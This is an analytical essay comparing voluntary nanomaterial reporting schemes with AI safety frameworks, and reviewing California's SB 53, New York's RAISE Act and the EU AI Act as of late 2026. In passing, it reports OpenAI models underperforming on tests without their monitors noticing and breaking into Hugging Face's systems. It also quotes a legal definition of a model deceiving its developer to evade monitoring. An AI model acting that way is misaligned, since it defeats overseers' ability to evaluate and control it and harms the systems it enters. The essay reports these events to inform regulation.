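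Tournas and Bowman are more specific about insurers, which they call "quasi-regulators". Munich Re was writing about the liability risks of nanotechnology in 2002, before the British academies published their study, and in 2010 Lexington Insurance launched a policy for nanomaterial manufacturers, though it no longer seems to be on sale. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that some insurers made a risk management programme a condition of liability cover, but does not say how many. Insurers may have improved practices inside factories, but they did not get many companies to report to Defra or the EPA.

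Marchant's most useful evidence is his recollection of a private meeting with American federal agencies. He told the Carnegie Council that it took place some 15 years earlier, which would be about 2006. He recalled that every agency there expected to rely on soft law for the next decade, because it could not write regulations without definitions and methods of measurement. Their forecast was good, as the EPA did not issue its reporting rule until January 2017. Marchant overlooked that rule when he wrote, in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), that the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

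Maynard and Dudley (2023) drew a different lesson in The Conversation, in an article that accompanied their commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*. They credit nanotechnology's success to the wide range of people who helped shape its development, including campaigners, teachers and others with no technical knowledge. They complain that AI policy has relied too much on company executives and technical experts. Their evidence is largely Maynard's own experience, including co-chairing a US government working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects. Broad consultation may well have helped the field keep the public's trust, but it did not produce safety data. Most companies did not report to Defra or the EPA, although both had consulted widely.

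Microsoft returned to the precedent in 2025, after asking experts in eight fields, including nanoscience, what people who test AI could learn from the history of those fields. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* concludes that risk thresholds for general-purpose technologies are difficult to set in the abstract, because the danger depends on the use. In Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the company's policy director Amanda Craig Deckard gives the example of nanoparticles in electronics, medicines and building materials, which reach people in very different ways. She wants companies to test both the AI model and the finished product.

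This lesson concerns thresholds, not whether a scheme is voluntary. It is a fair warning about frameworks that define danger by what a model can do, but it also suits a company that sells models to other businesses, since it makes those businesses responsible for part of the testing. The nanotechnology record does not support the lesson in every case, because the Edinburgh team learned something important about long nanotubes by testing the tubes themselves, with no particular product in mind.

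### The argument for compulsion

Critics of voluntary frameworks can draw a good argument from the nanomaterial schemes. A company has the most to lose by reporting a material that may be dangerous, which is the kind regulators most need to hear about. The American results fit this argument, since companies sent very few toxicity studies and showed little interest in new tests until the EPA began ordering them.

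If the argument holds for AI, developers will publish policies and reassuring results but hold back evidence that could delay a product. Competition strengthens the argument, because a company that delays alone may lose customers to competitors. RAND cites competitive pressure as one reason to question whether self-regulation can adequately secure advanced AI. Marchant, who supports soft law, accepts that the "good guys" tend to comply with it and the "bad guys" do not.

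Compulsory reporting also produced little evidence of hazard, because neither the French nor the American rules made companies test anything. The record therefore supports a duty to test more strongly than a duty to report.

OpenAI's recent conduct also fits the argument poorly. The company published evidence that Astra could underperform on tests without its monitors noticing, and it confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its internal standards. These disclosures show that OpenAI does not release only flattering results, but nobody outside the company knows what else it found, so it may have withheld other unfavorable results.

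### The argument that the schemes were badly designed

Defenders of voluntary schemes can reply that Defra and the EPA ran poor ones. Neither offered companies a worthwhile reward or prepared a law to take effect if they didn't take part. The EPA's earlier programme for high-volume chemicals, which was backed by a believable threat of regulation, did much better. On this view, the nanomaterial schemes show that companies tend not to report when the government gives them little reason to.

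Officials also had a reason to begin with a voluntary request, because a legal duty needs a definition of what it covers and toxicologists were still arguing about how to measure a dose. Bergeson (2007), in *Good Governance*, thought the EPA had good reason to prefer a voluntary approach "at this time". AI has a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues describe risk management for general-purpose AI as "nascent" and caution that some methods will not suit every developer.

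Other industries offer better models for voluntary AI frameworks. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that groups of companies in aviation and nuclear power have been key to improving safety. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that limited immunity from enforcement encourages voluntary reports in aviation. The British government rejected a similar arrangement for nanomaterials in 2009. *Private Standards as Liability Shields* similarly proposes that American states protect AI developers from some lawsuits if their systems meet recognised standards for managing risk.

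These examples show that a voluntary scheme can work, but aviation and nuclear power also have some of the strictest compulsory testing of any industry. A company that joins a voluntary safety group in either industry already answers to a regulator. The high-volume chemicals programme had agreed tests as well as a threat of regulation. None of the three shows that a better-designed scheme would have been enough for nanomaterials, where companies had neither a strong regulator nor a settled set of tests.

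The claim that law had to wait for the science is weaker still. France opened its compulsory register five years before the OECD adapted its inhalation tests to nanomaterials. Many declarations were poor, but officials learned from the register who was handling nanomaterials and in what quantities. Although unsettled science made it hard to write a rule about safe doses, a government could still ask companies what they sold.

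### The argument that AI is too different

A sceptic could argue that the nanomaterial record is irrelevant to AI because the two technologies have so little in common. Defra and the EPA asked small manufacturers to send existing files to a government office, whereas frontier AI developers are among the most closely watched companies in the world and write their own rules about products that can act on their own. Johnson and Bowman, in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI may need a new kind of legal response, while some other technologies need only adjustments to existing law.

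AI models also differ from nanomaterials in having no physical form. Inspectors can find the factory where nanotubes are made, but an AI model is a set of numbers that people with access can copy. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that things without a physical form are much harder to govern. The American government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but determined users still obtained it.

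A precedent can be useful even when the two cases are not much alike overall, as the sceptic rightly says of these two, if the feature that caused the result in one is also present in the other. For example, the makers of sunscreens and AI models may both know more about their products' dangers than any regulator does. It is therefore more useful to ask whether each difference makes voluntary frameworks more or less likely to work for AI than they were for nanomaterials.

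| Feature | Nanomaterial schemes | AI safety frameworks | Likely effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Hundreds, perhaps 1,000 | 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments, with fewer at the frontier | More AI companies take part |
| Resources | Most manufacturers thought to have fewer than 20 staff | Mostly large or well-funded companies | More AI companies take part |
| Public attention | Low, and companies could drop the word "nano" | Constant | More AI companies publish, but bad news costs them more |
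| What is asked for | Existing data, or help with new tests | A published policy, tests, and delay if the results are bad | Publishing is easier than reporting, but compliance can cost more |
| Who sets the standard | Government wrote the questions, but nobody had a safe limit | Each company | An AI company can comply with a weak promise |
| Who can check | Officials, who could not see what companies left out | Mostly the company itself | Little difference |
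| Threat of law | Vague, with no date | Vague in 2023, much nearer by 2026 | AI companies have more reason to take part now |
| Type of harm | Mainly slow illness, perhaps decades later | Can be sudden, and may be very large | Some AI failures come to light sooner, but may be harder to reverse |

The last column is inference, since nobody has measured these effects. Several of the differences also interact. For instance, a large company in a small field is easy to name, so journalists notice if it publishes nothing.

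Public attention made nanomaterial companies disclose less, because they could escape it by taking "nano" off the label. An AI developer cannot escape attention this way, because AI is what its customers are paying for. It can still withhold a particular test result, so public interest probably does more to make companies publish a policy than to make them publish everything they know.

Voluntary action may work better for AI than for nanomaterials in one respect, because harm from AI can appear sooner. Any cancers that nanotubes cause may appear only after the managers who made the decisions have retired. OpenAI paused some of its training soon after the Hugging Face breach. Quick feedback gives a company a reason to correct mistakes it can survive, but it is much less useful if the first serious mistake is a disaster.

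### Cheap disclosure and costly evidence

The simplest prediction from the nanomaterial record is that few AI companies will take part. It has already failed. In the American programme, the number of participants was about 18% of the number of companies and trade associations the EPA had approached. At that rate, the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments would have produced about four frameworks:

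20 × 18% = 3.6

At least 12 of the 20 AI companies that promised to publish a safety framework have done so, including the leading American developers. Comparing them with the companies the EPA contacted makes the AI companies look better than they should, because the EPA's contacts had made no such promise. Still, a forecast of participation based on the nanomaterial schemes would have been wrong about the AI companies that matter most.

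A narrower comparison does better. The EPA's Basic Program, which asked for existing information, drew 29 organisations, but only four companies joined the In-Depth Program, which asked for new data:

4 ÷ 29 = 14%

In both cases, companies may provide only what is easy for them to give. Publishing a framework takes little effort for a company with thousands of staff. If the parallel holds, AI developers will probably be reluctant to pay for dangerous-capability tests, let outsiders check the results, or delay a product because of those results.

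The parallel between nanomaterials and AI fails on testing, since OpenAI's testing of Astra went far beyond what most nanomaterial companies offered to do. One reason may be that such tests are useful to the business. A test of how well a model finds software flaws also shows how well it does a job that customers will pay for, whereas a 90-day inhalation study does not help a company sell nanotubes.

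The parallel is stronger on outside checking, since the Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks lack truly independent audits. Bengio and colleagues note that much AI development happens out of public view, which is why some governance schemes protect staff who report risks. An outside audit costs a large developer little money. The main drawback for the company is losing some control over how the result is interpreted.

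Delay is the most expensive of the three. In his Carnegie Council article, Marchant argued that guidelines work best when every company has a reason to follow them, and that AI is a difficult case because some guidelines will reduce profits. OpenAI bore such a cost when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders do not know how often companies have found a serious problem and released the model anyway.

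The gap between the two EPA programmes is thus a better guide to voluntary AI frameworks than the low turnout, but the comparison needs correcting because the difficult steps differ. For nanomaterials, the difficult step was producing evidence. AI developers already produce a good deal of it, and their difficult steps are letting someone else judge the evidence and acting on an unwelcome result. This inference rests on a few companies and one withheld model, and a series of independent audits or further cancelled releases would weaken it.

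### The pause on recombinant DNA

Genetic engineering is the best-known case of scientists restraining themselves before they understood a risk. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a modified microbe might spread and cause cancer in people. According to Vermeer, many leading scientists voluntarily stopped such experiments, and a committee of scientists then recommended a worldwide pause on certain kinds until the hazards were better understood.

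In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. Most were scientists, but lawyers, journalists and officials also attended, and the Soviet Union sent five delegates. They agreed to resume the research under restrictions, which the US government then largely adopted in its guidelines. Vermeer quotes Paul Berg's 2008 account that the pause had been "universally observed in academic and industrial research centres". Berg was not a neutral witness, because he had led the call for the pause, but historians widely regard the episode as a success.

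The science was at least as immature as nanotoxicology was in 2006, since nobody had yet shown that the feared microbes could exist. Biologists still followed a voluntary rule, so unsettled science alone cannot explain why nanomaterial companies did not report.

Grant money may well explain why laboratories followed the guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health. The agency funded much of the country's biomedical research and made compliance a condition of its grants. A university laboratory that broke the guidelines risked its income, so they were voluntary only for those who could do without the money. Marchant proposes making funding for AI conditional in the same way, and the Dutch government used this method to enforce the European nanotechnology code.

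But grant conditions cannot explain the pause, which came before the guidelines. Scientists may have feared that ignoring the committee would hurt their next grant application, but that would not apply to the industrial laboratories that Berg says also complied. Funding conditions probably kept up compliance after the guidelines appeared and played a smaller part in the original pause. Figures comparing publicly funded and private laboratories in the late 1970s would be a better test.

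Three other features probably helped. The pause was temporary and covered only some experiments, so each laboratory gave up little. It also delayed rivals equally. And scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, so anyone who broke the rule would have had to reveal it to get that credit. A nanomaterial company, by contrast, could sell its product for years without telling anyone what was in it. That these features helped is an inference from how academic science works, and Vermeer gives more weight to scientists' agreement about what was acceptable.

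A later case shows that such agreement can be fragile. After researchers developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR, scientists publicly called for a pause on editing human embryos that would become children. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited such embryos. He had broken Chinese regulations and later received a three-year prison sentence. Other researchers had known about the work but not stopped it.

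Nearly every geneticist complied with that norm, and it still failed. When one person can cause the harm, the proportion who comply is a poor measure of success. When a company didn't report its nanomaterials, the EPA's list had a gap, but the other reports were still useful. Frontier AI may be closer to gene editing, since 12 careful developers cannot make up for a thirteenth that releases a dangerous model.

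Like the biologists of 1974, AI developers are few and watch one another closely. But they have much more money at stake, and they can profit from a model without publishing how they built it. A pause would also have to bind companies in rival countries. The Asilomar case is good evidence that restraint is possible under uncertainty, but weaker evidence that it would survive commercial competition.

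### How much can two schemes prove?

The failures of Defra's and the EPA's schemes are a small sample, and they were hardly independent. Both agencies approached the same young industry within two years of each other. EPA officials had studied other countries' schemes, and large chemical companies operate in both markets. Australia's scheme also had a low response, but it covered the same technology.

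An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a pessimist believes that voluntary schemes fail 90% of the time when the science is unsettled, and a moderate believes they fail 50% of the time. An observer starts by thinking each equally likely to be right, then looks at the evidence. If the two nanomaterial schemes count as independent failures, the pessimist would have expected that result with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the moderate with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The observer should now give the pessimist a probability of:

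0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.25) = 76%

The same calculation gives quite different answers if the observer counts the cases differently.

| Evidence | Pessimist's probability of seeing it | Moderate's probability of seeing it | Chance that the pessimist is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent failures | 0.81 | 0.25 | 76% |
| Two failures that count as one | 0.90 | 0.50 | 64% |
| Two independent failures and one success | 0.081 | 0.125 | 39% |

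In this example, a single success, such as the recombinant DNA pause, more than cancels out both failures. One can reasonably object that a pause among scientists is too different from a reporting scheme for companies to go into the same calculation. But the objection applies equally to AI frameworks, which are not reporting schemes either.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because nanomaterials provide examples of failure while Asilomar and aviation provide examples of success. *International harmonization of nanotechnology governance* calls the effects of nanotechnology's international soft law programmes "inconsistent and limited to date", but still identifies useful lessons in them. A proper estimate would need a list of voluntary schemes compiled by someone who didn't know their outcomes, and the Arizona researchers' four fields are only a start.

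Comparisons within the nanomaterial record are more informative than its two failures. Nanotube makers offered to share the cost of testing once the EPA had begun to order it. This is only one episode in one industry, but it isolates a cause better than any comparison between nanotubes and AI models can. It suggests that companies' cooperation depends on the consequences of refusing, which governments can change.

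## Do the new AI laws supply what the nanomaterial schemes lacked?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws under which a large AI developer can be fined for not disclosing how it manages serious risks. The voluntary schemes run by Defra and the EPA had no such penalty. The new laws also handle confidentiality better than Defra did. They do less to ensure that outsiders check a developer's evidence, and they mostly let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

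### Which laws apply in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not apply until 1 January 2027. It was originally due to start 90 days after becoming law, but legislators replaced most of the text and moved the date in 2026. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

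The EU AI Act (2024) has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Act lets the European Commission fine them from August 2026, and gives them until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties began. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, but not these duties.

The United States has no general federal law on private AI systems. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that a Department of Justice task force targets state AI laws, including California's. The task force can ask a court to strike down a state law but cannot repeal one. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that overrides it, so an act of Congress could end it quickly.

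### What developers must disclose

New York's legislators copied much of California's text. Both laws cover "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and place the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside testers and manages models that only its own staff use. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

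The European threshold for the strictest duties is 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American one. A company can show that it meets those duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must still satisfy the Act another way.

| Fault in the nanomaterial schemes | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
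|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | Publish a framework and model reports, and report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | Much the same, but to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Report incidents to the EU's AI Office, and give it a framework and model reports under the Code |
| No deadline with consequences | 15 days for most incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 2 to 15 days under the Code, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
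| No required safety data | Only results of the assessments in the company's own framework | Same as California | The Act requires model evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Unresolved confidentiality | Incident reports exempt from public records requests | Same as California | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| No outside check | Company must state how far outsiders took part | Same as California | The Code expects outside evaluation, with exceptions, and the Commission can evaluate models itself |
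| No protection for those who report bad news | Covers staff who work on the most serious risks | None in the Act | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act |

Both American laws require companies to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other incidents, California gives a company 15 days after it discovers the incident, while New York gives it 72 hours after it has good reason to believe that one has happened, so a company in New York has less to gain from a slow internal inquiry.

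Both states require frontier developers of any size to report incidents, but their penalty clauses cover only large developers. A small company that trained a very powerful model would have to report incidents but would not be fined for failing to do so.

The size of the penalties also differs greatly. For a company at the $500 million threshold, California's maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue, although a company can commit several violations. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum would be:

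3% × €20 billion = €600 million

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement of their ownership and contacts. They must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. A late filer can owe $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size, but the regulator must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Officials will therefore know which companies they are dealing with, which Defra and the EPA never did, and reporters can check the list for missing names.

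### Enforcing a standard that the company wrote

Since experts have not agreed on a danger threshold, California's legislators did not set one. Their law requires developers to define and publish their own thresholds and follow them. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

This lets a legislature act before the science is ready, and it changes the legal status of frameworks companies had already written. If OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework, it used to answer only to its board and its critics. Now, if it breaks a framework it publishes to comply with SB 53, it violates state law.

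The weakness of enforcing companies' own frameworks is that modest ones are easier to comply with. Suppose one developer promises an outside audit before every release, and another promises only to consider an audit where appropriate. If both release a model without an audit, only the first has broken the law, although their conduct was identical. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the first company to soften its wording.

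The law limits this only slightly. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it needs no one's permission, and the wording appears to let it act on the change before publishing it. New York's version requires each framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, whereas California's omits those words. That gives New York's officials a better argument against vague promises, but they still cannot choose the thresholds.

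The European rules are stricter about testing. The Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find, so a company can't avoid testing by leaving it out of its framework. This fills a gap left by the compulsory nanomaterial registers, which never required anyone to test a material. But under the Code, developers still set their own levels of acceptable risk, which they must justify to the AI Office's satisfaction.

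### The breach that California's law did not cover

The first serious case exposed a different problem. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The definition helps to explain why. A "critical safety incident" has to be one of four things:

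- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

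The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A break-in that hurts nobody and does less damage than that does not fit the first three descriptions. It would fit the fourth only if the model had also deceived its own developer, and even then officials and the company could disagree about whether the catastrophic risk had materially increased. New York uses the same definition, so its faster deadline would not have helped.

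The Code of Practice calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not it injures anyone. This provision might have covered the Hugging Face breach, depending on whether officials considered it serious and whether the Act applied to models that OpenAI was still testing.

A regulator that hears only about disasters has little chance to prevent the first one. Suppose that one break-in by an AI model in every thousand leads to a catastrophe. The chance that 100 break-ins include none is:

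0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

In that case the regulator would probably receive no reports and might conclude that nothing was wrong. The Royal Commission's proposed duty for nanomaterials would have started much earlier, when a company reasonably suspected a risk. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments come closer to this, but they depend on what the company chose to assess.

The laws could have used a simpler trigger for reports. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the company sent notices where a model had bypassed someone's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. A company can decide whether a model bypassed a password without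 judging whether the incident could lead to a catastrophe. A legal duty based on similar criteria would have produced about 100 reports, few enough for a state office to read.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. Moses describes that bill as requiring safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. Wiener has an interest in defending his earlier bill, and a broader testing requirement would not by itself have improved the definition of an incident. But the Hugging Face case supports his view that the compromise, SB 53, left out something important.

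### Secrecy and outside checks

California and New York exempt incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests, a firmer promise of confidentiality than Defra could make. A company can also remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The EPA had no such explanation for the toxicity data it was missing.

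The public will see much less. From January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an annual summary of incidents that does not name the companies, and New York's summaries start a year later. Nobody outside government can yet count the reports filed under SB 53. State officials may share reports with other agencies, but French experience with confidential nanomaterial declarations suggests that the data will be of little use unless they actively do so.

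*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, but it provides less clearly for verification, because it does not give the emergency office power to inspect a model or order a test. A company can comply with the rule on outside evaluators by reporting that none took part. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They know the law well, but one has since joined the emergency office and another has joined Anthropic, so not all are disinterested.

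California has started to fill this gap. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September. Moses explains that SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors but does not require any developer to use them. A company that passes an audit can cite it in court if someone later sues over harm from its AI, but the audit does not settle the case. This is a modest version of the liability protection that legal scholars once proposed for nanomaterial companies. A second law, AB 1405, sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors, starting in 2029.

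On 18 September Newsom also ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations by 16 November on compulsory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Audits in California remain voluntary until legislators act on those recommendations.

A new research centre at Binghamton University will assess advanced AI systems and help the New York state office review companies' frameworks, according to a Chinese-language news report, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). The state hopes to involve more than 80 researchers, who could make the reviews much better informed if companies give them enough access. The RAISE Act does not guarantee that access.

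### Staff who report problems

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager able to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

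This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed it. An engineer in another department who notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. The general law offers some protection, so "illusion" overstates the case, but a dangerous model may not break any law.

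Another limit is that SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. An employee who believes that an evaluator has received an incomplete account can safely tell the attorney general, but not necessarily the evaluator. Duball, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed being OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research during reviews of the Hugging Face breach. The company said the employees had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, and outsiders do not have enough evidence to judge who was right.

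### The first enforcement

The Hugging Face breach did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of it. He served OpenAI with a subpoena for information at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

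Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the case alleges deceptive safety claims and public nuisance. A state can sue on both grounds without a special AI law, although SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The court has yet to test Bonta's allegations. If he succeeds, developers will have a strong reason to make their safety claims accurate, and perhaps to make fewer of them.

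New York has no cases yet but is preparing to enforce its law. Its AI office opened registration on 10 November, and companies have until 1 January to register. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that the office made that hire only in September. The state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

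The federal government has meanwhile chosen a voluntary approach. In an agreement with the White House, OpenAI and other developers promised stronger internal oversight and independent audits. Duball reports that the agreement is not binding and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first version. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said companies would have to make the commitments more specific. The agreement goes further than SB 53 on audits, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring it.

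### Is it too early to require disclosure?

Critics of early regulation worry that legislators will choose a poor measure and be stuck with it. Ziosi and colleagues accept that acting too soon can entrench ineffective policies, but they think waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations illustrates the risk of acting too soon. It measures the computing used to train a model, which is easy to count but only loosely related to what the model can do. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, dangerous ones could fall below the threshold.

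California's legislators expected this. From January 2027, the state's technology department must review the main definitions every year and recommend changes. It can only recommend them, however, and France still uses a definition of nanomaterials based on one that the European Commission has since revised.

A second worry is that companies will produce paperwork that nobody can use. Some of each transparency report is routine, such as the developer's web address and the languages the model supports, but the more serious problem is that results will be hard to compare. California's legislators wrote that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but they let every company choose its own tests. One developer might publish the share of forbidden requests its model refused, and another the opinion of an expert panel. French officials had a similar problem when they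 let nanomaterial companies answer "information unavailable".

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The argument is strongest for plain facts, such as when a company released a model, who tested it, whether the testers found a way past its safeguards, and which outside systems the model entered without permission. Reporting them takes staff time but doesn't require agreement on how much risk is acceptable, and the same was true when nanotube makers were asked what they sold.

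The argument is weaker for the parts of SB 53 that depend on judgement, such as its definition of an incident. A company has to estimate whether a model's deception shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a kind of question experts cannot yet answer reliably. Legislators could reduce this problem by basing the reporting duty on events. New York's office may already be able to do so, since the RAISE Act lets it consider further reporting requirements without a new law.

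Even very good reports would not settle whether a particular model should go on sale. Neither American law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release or lets officials block its release. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it would need evidence that the risk was serious. 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not commit to automatically holding back a model that had not passed an independent safety test.
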